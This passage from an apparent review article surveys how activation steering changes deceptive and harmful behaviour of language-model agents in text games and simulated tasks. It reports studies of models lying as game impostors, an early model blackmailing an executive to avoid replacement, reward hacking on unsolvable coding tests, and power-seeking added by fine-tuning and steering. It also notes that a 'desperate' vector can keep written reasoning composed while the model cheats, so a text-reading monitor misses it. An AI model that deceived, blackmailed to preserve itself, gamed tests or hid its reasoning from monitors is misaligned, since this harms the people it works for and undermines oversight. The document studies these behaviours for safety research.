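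All these results come from models that are small by current standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives scores for eight much more capable models. It took the scores in May 2026 from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a research organization where several of Zou's co-authors work. The dashboard uses only the deception part of MACHIAVELLI. It also includes the harm score from TextQuests, in which models play 25 adventure games from the 1980s by typing commands. Lower scores are better on both.

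| Model | MACHIAVELLI (deception) | TextQuests harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0 | 20.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 66.1 | 19.5 |

If the MACHIAVELLI column is relative to the random agent, these models deceive about half as often as LLaMA 2 7B, which scored 107. But the index doesn't give the column's scale, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, which announced the dashboard, gives only the range of the overall risk index, 0 to 100.

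A harm score is of little use if it just tracks how capable a model is. The Future of Life Institute says that the dashboard's six safety tests have a low correlation with general capabilities, citing a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues. That claim is about the six tests as a group and doesn't establish what MACHIAVELLI measures. The two text-game tests rank the eight models differently, with a rank correlation of about −0.24. GPT-5.5 is the best on one and the second worst on the other. The two tests can hardly both be measuring a single tendency to behave badly in stories, although the trade-off between deception and other harms might explain some of the disagreement.

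The benchmark's labels are also noisy. In one pair of options from Guo and colleagues, the power label flags taking an afternoon nap instead of pretending to be a rich guest on the list. Their classifier gave a 97% probability that the pretense was the worse option, which seems right. They conclude that the annotations and the classifier's bias toward options in a certain position limit how well any such detector can score.

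Ability affects harm scores in at least one way, because an agent that gets further into a story has more chances to do harm. Phan and colleagues had models play TextQuests with and without the games' official hint booklets, for up to 500 steps. With hints, GPT-5's progress rose from 37.8% to 71.2% and its harm score from 17.2 to 21.8. Harm scores rose with hints for nine of the twelve models in their main results.

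But agents that make the same progress can still differ in how much harm they do. Without hints, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 got equally far, at about 31%, but Grok 4 had a harm score of 30.4 and o3 had 18.7. Comparing agents that do about equally well is therefore more informative than looking at a harm score alone. Zou and colleagues' result for the 7B model allows such a comparison, because the steered and unsteered versions won almost the same share of the points.

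## Steering agents at run time in other games and simulated tasks

LoRRA changes a model once, before it plays. Activation steering changes the model's activations while it plays, usually by adding a vector. If $h$ is the activation of a token at a chosen layer, $v$ the vector and $\alpha$ the strength, the later layers receive

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Steering adds the same vector at every token, so it affects both how an agent processes the scenes it reads and which actions it writes. An operator can change the strength or switch steering off between scenes. A LoRRA adapter's effect, by contrast, can vary with what the model is reading, because the adapter multiplies its input by a matrix.

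Adding a vector to a model's activations can change the action an agent takes. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues on models that choose between software tools. They added the average difference between the activations for two tools, and the model usually switched to the other tool and filled in that tool's arguments correctly. This is easier than steering a MACHIAVELLI player, because a tool does the same thing every time, unlike a numbered action in the games.

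### Correcting only some tokens

Steering with constant strength also alters tokens that need no correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods designed to leave those tokens unchanged.

To find an honesty direction, Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 50 scenarios in which it had supposedly made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered each one twice, once with an instruction to report truthfully and once with an instruction to deflect. They averaged the activations over each answer and fitted a logistic regression classifier to separate honest answers from dishonest ones. The classifier gives a unit-length direction $\hat v$ and a threshold $m$.

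As the model runs, both methods compute each token's position along that direction, $\rho = h^\mathsf{T}\hat v$. If $\rho$ is at or above $m$, the token stays as it is. Otherwise the "target" method moves it to a fixed position $s$, and the "mirror" method moves it across the threshold by an amount that depends on how far below it was:

$$h'_{\text{target}} = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \qquad\qquad h'_{\text{mirror}} = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

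This example reuses the invented direction (0.6, 0.8), with a threshold of 1. The activation (2, 1) is at position 2, above the threshold, so neither method changes it. The activation (−1, 0.5) is at −0.2, which is 1.2 below the threshold. With $\alpha$ = 1, the mirror method moves it to (0.44, 2.42), which is at 2.2, or 1.2 above the threshold. An activation at 0.9 would move only to 1.1. The target method with $s$ = 3 would move both activations to 3.

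The actual settings were much stronger than this. The best mirror setting for honesty was $\alpha$ = 4, which moves a token from below the threshold to seven times as far above it.

Logistic regression worked here, although it steered poorly in Zou and colleagues' utility experiment. It may have worked because the direction it found was close to the difference between the average honest and dishonest activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 would mean the same direction). The two methods seem to give different directions mainly when the two groups of activations overlap.

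The results also depended on which tokens the methods could change. The model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty when instructed to deceive. The target method raised this score to 77 when applied to both the prompt and the answer, but only to 42 when applied to the answer alone. Much of the benefit therefore appears to come from changing how the model processes its instructions. This is relevant to game agents, which read a long scene and may write only a number.

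### Honest impostors in Among Us

Herbster and colleagues then used the same direction in a text version of *Among Us*, a game in which crewmates try to identify the impostors among them. The impostors usually lie about who they are. The researchers steered only the two impostors toward honesty and counted how often the crewmates won.

The table also includes two other tests of the same model. MASK measures how often a model stays honest when a prompt pressures it to contradict its own beliefs, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. All figures are percentages.

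| Steering | Crewmates win | Honest on MASK | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 53.6 | 82.2 |
| Target method | 95 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Mirror method | 80 | 75.5 | 78.9 |

These effects are far larger than LoRRA's in the MACHIAVELLI games. But win rates don't measure whether an agent lied. An impostor might lose because it confessed, or because it made bad moves and argued incoherently.

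Some of the target method's 95% could reflect worse play, because the method lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues rule out this second explanation on the grounds that neither method measurably reduces the model's abilities. But they explain elsewhere that many neutral tokens in this model fall below the honesty threshold, so the target method "corrects" text that has nothing to do with lying. The mirror method's 80% is better evidence for the honesty explanation, since that method lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points. The MASK scores also support the honesty explanation, because they are based on the answers themselves. I would be more confident with a count of the impostors' false statements or a comparison with steering along a random direction.

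Steering toward honesty also lowered the impostors' win rate from 51% to 20% or 5%, whereas the steered models in MACHIAVELLI kept their points. An impostor almost has to lie to win, so steering can hardly remove the lies without also making it hard to win.

### Deception features that did not stop a lie

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *The Secret Agenda*, using a similar game and a model from the same release, Llama 3.3 70B. They adapted the party game *Secret Hitler* and gave models an invented transcript of the first rounds. The model secretly leads one team, the other players demand to know its allegiance, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

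DeLeeuw and colleagues tried to prevent the lie with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Another language model usually labels the features. The researchers searched for labels related to deception and turned the matching features down as far as the tool allowed, and in some cases up. They report testing more than 100 such features, but the model, whose real role was "Slugmaster", kept claiming to be a Snail. The tool did work on simpler concepts. For example, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

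The conflicting results could well come from how each team found its directions. Herbster and colleagues compared the model's own honest and dishonest answers to the same questions, then tried every layer and several strengths to see which changed its behavior most. DeLeeuw and colleagues relied on feature labels. A feature labeled "deception" may respond to text about deception, such as a story of betrayal, but stay inactive when the model itself lies. In their tests on a Gemma model, most of the deception features stayed inactive during obvious lies, which fits this explanation. Turning down an inactive feature would be unlikely to help. Lying may also depend on many features at once, in which case adjusting them one by one could fail to change the behavior.

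Some further evidence suggests that the method matters more than the game. Herbster and colleagues report that the creators of the *Among Us* test found steering ineffective there. They credit their own success to better training examples and a careful choice of layer. Still, none of these studies tested this directly by trying the Herbster direction on the Secret Agenda transcript.

DeLeeuw and colleagues got better results with unlabeled features. In a simulated insider-trading task with 149 prompts, the overall pattern of features separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades. They may only distinguish responses that place an order from those that don't, so this is weak evidence of a signal for dishonesty.

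### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

A steering direction can represent something other than the bad act itself, such as an emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion directions. To find these directions, the researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations typical of each emotion.

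In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely uses blackmail in this test.

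The second experiment used programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, for example because the time limit was too short. The model could still pass the tests by reward hacking, which here means exploiting a flaw in the tests without solving the problem. Again, "desperate" steering made reward hacking more common and "calm" steering made it less common.

Both tests count the bad act directly, so their results are easier to interpret than a win rate. When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the model cheated with outbursts such as "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss this.

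Stronger steering did not always produce more of the same behavior. A moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which lost it its leverage. Anthropic also found that reducing the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, so an operator who subtracts nervousness to make an agent calmer might also make it more dangerous.

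*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports a similar result for a much smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed an executive in about two thirds of runs on one prompt. The direction in its activations that best predicted blackmail had little success when used for standard steering, but steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction did make blackmail more or less frequent.

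### Power-seeking on its own

None of these experiments steers power-seeking, and LoRRA changed power-seeking and morality together. To try to separate the two, an independent researcher fine-tuned two layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of a scheming, power-hungry character at work, after filtering out examples with openly malicious intent. A language model then graded the fine-tuned model's answers for power-seeking and for general misalignment, meaning malicious, illegal or unethical behavior.

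Across five kinds of scenario, the fine-tuned model averaged 54 out of 100 for power-seeking and 46 for misalignment, while the original model scored low on both. The researcher concluded that the two are distinct, but the 8-point gap is modest. Training on power-seeking evidently also made the model considerably more misaligned in general.

The researcher also subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's and added the difference to the original model. This had almost no effect at a strength of 1. At 3 and 5, power-seeking rose sharply, and some answers switched between public-spirited advice and talk of controlling the narrative. Adding the difference can therefore transfer power-seeking from one model to another, but the researcher did not test whether subtracting it makes an agent seek less power.

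Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and likewise found power-seeking among the easiest to amplify, compared with prompting for it. This too is evidence about adding the trait, so it gives at least as much reason to worry about misuse as to expect that steering can reduce power-seeking.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

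A steering vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about a different behavior. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the smaller of the two that Zou and colleagues steered in the games.

On average, steering increased the model's preference for the answer that showed the desired behavior. But it made that answer less likely on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

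Steering a model in the wrong direction doesn't always change its choice. If the model strongly favors returning a lost wallet, a small push toward keeping it makes no difference. But in a long game some choices will be close, and one bad choice can change the course of the story. The agent's average behavior over many games can improve even if it behaves worse in particular scenes.

Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, which a developer can check in advance. Steering may be less reliable for a concept as varied as power, though they did not test power in MACHIAVELLI's sense.

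### Side effects on other traits

Even a vector that reliably changes its target behavior can change other behaviors. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods, including LAT, to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered a few behaviors, such as showing bias and inventing facts, and measured how the others changed.

Social behaviors, such as not flattering the user, declined most, by up to 76%. Steering that weakened a model's safeguards also reduced its accuracy on commonsense moral questions by up to 26%. Reasoning ability barely changed, so an ordinary capability test would have missed most of the damage. Attempts to reduce invented facts also shifted one model's political positions to the left and another's to the right.

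Applying a vector only when the prompt resembles the target cases reduced these side effects but didn't eliminate them. It worked badly for bias because the prompts looked too much like ordinary ones, so the vector was applied to ordinary prompts too. The target method had much the same problem with neutral tokens in Llama.

Siu and colleagues did not steer toward morality or away from power, so their figures can't be used to predict the side effects of doing so. But the figures suggest that it is worth measuring more than the target behavior, because a game agent that steals less might also flatter more, and the benchmark would not necessarily record that as harm.

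### Strengths that change between chat and agents

Developers usually choose a steering strength by looking at chat answers. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) tested whether the same strength works when the model is an agent that reasons, calls tools and reads the results over several turns. The tools were dummies with fixed outputs. For each model, Pinto tried a range of strengths and estimated the one that produced half of the full effect on the behavior, which in these examples is refusing requests.

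| Model | Half-effect strength in chat | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 |

The units differ between models, so figures are comparable only within a row. As an agent, Gemma needed 62% of the steering strength it needed in chat, and Qwen2.5-7B needed about the same share. The small difference for Qwen2.5-3B could be chance. Llama was the only model with a clear increase, needing about a fifth more strength than in chat, but under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths, its margin of error includes no change.

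Testing at a single strength can therefore be misleading. In Pinto's comparison, the effect on Llama in the agent setting ranged from 7% of the effect in chat at a low steering strength to 111% at a high one. Someone who tested only the low strength would conclude that steering hardly works in agents.

Increasing the steering strength to be safe is not a good solution either. Bas and Novak found that as strength increased, a trait usually became stronger up to a moderate level and then weaker, while the answers grew steadily less coherent. Across their trials, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. An agent this incoherent might do less harm only because it can no longer play, so any search for the right strength has to track both its task performance and its behavior.
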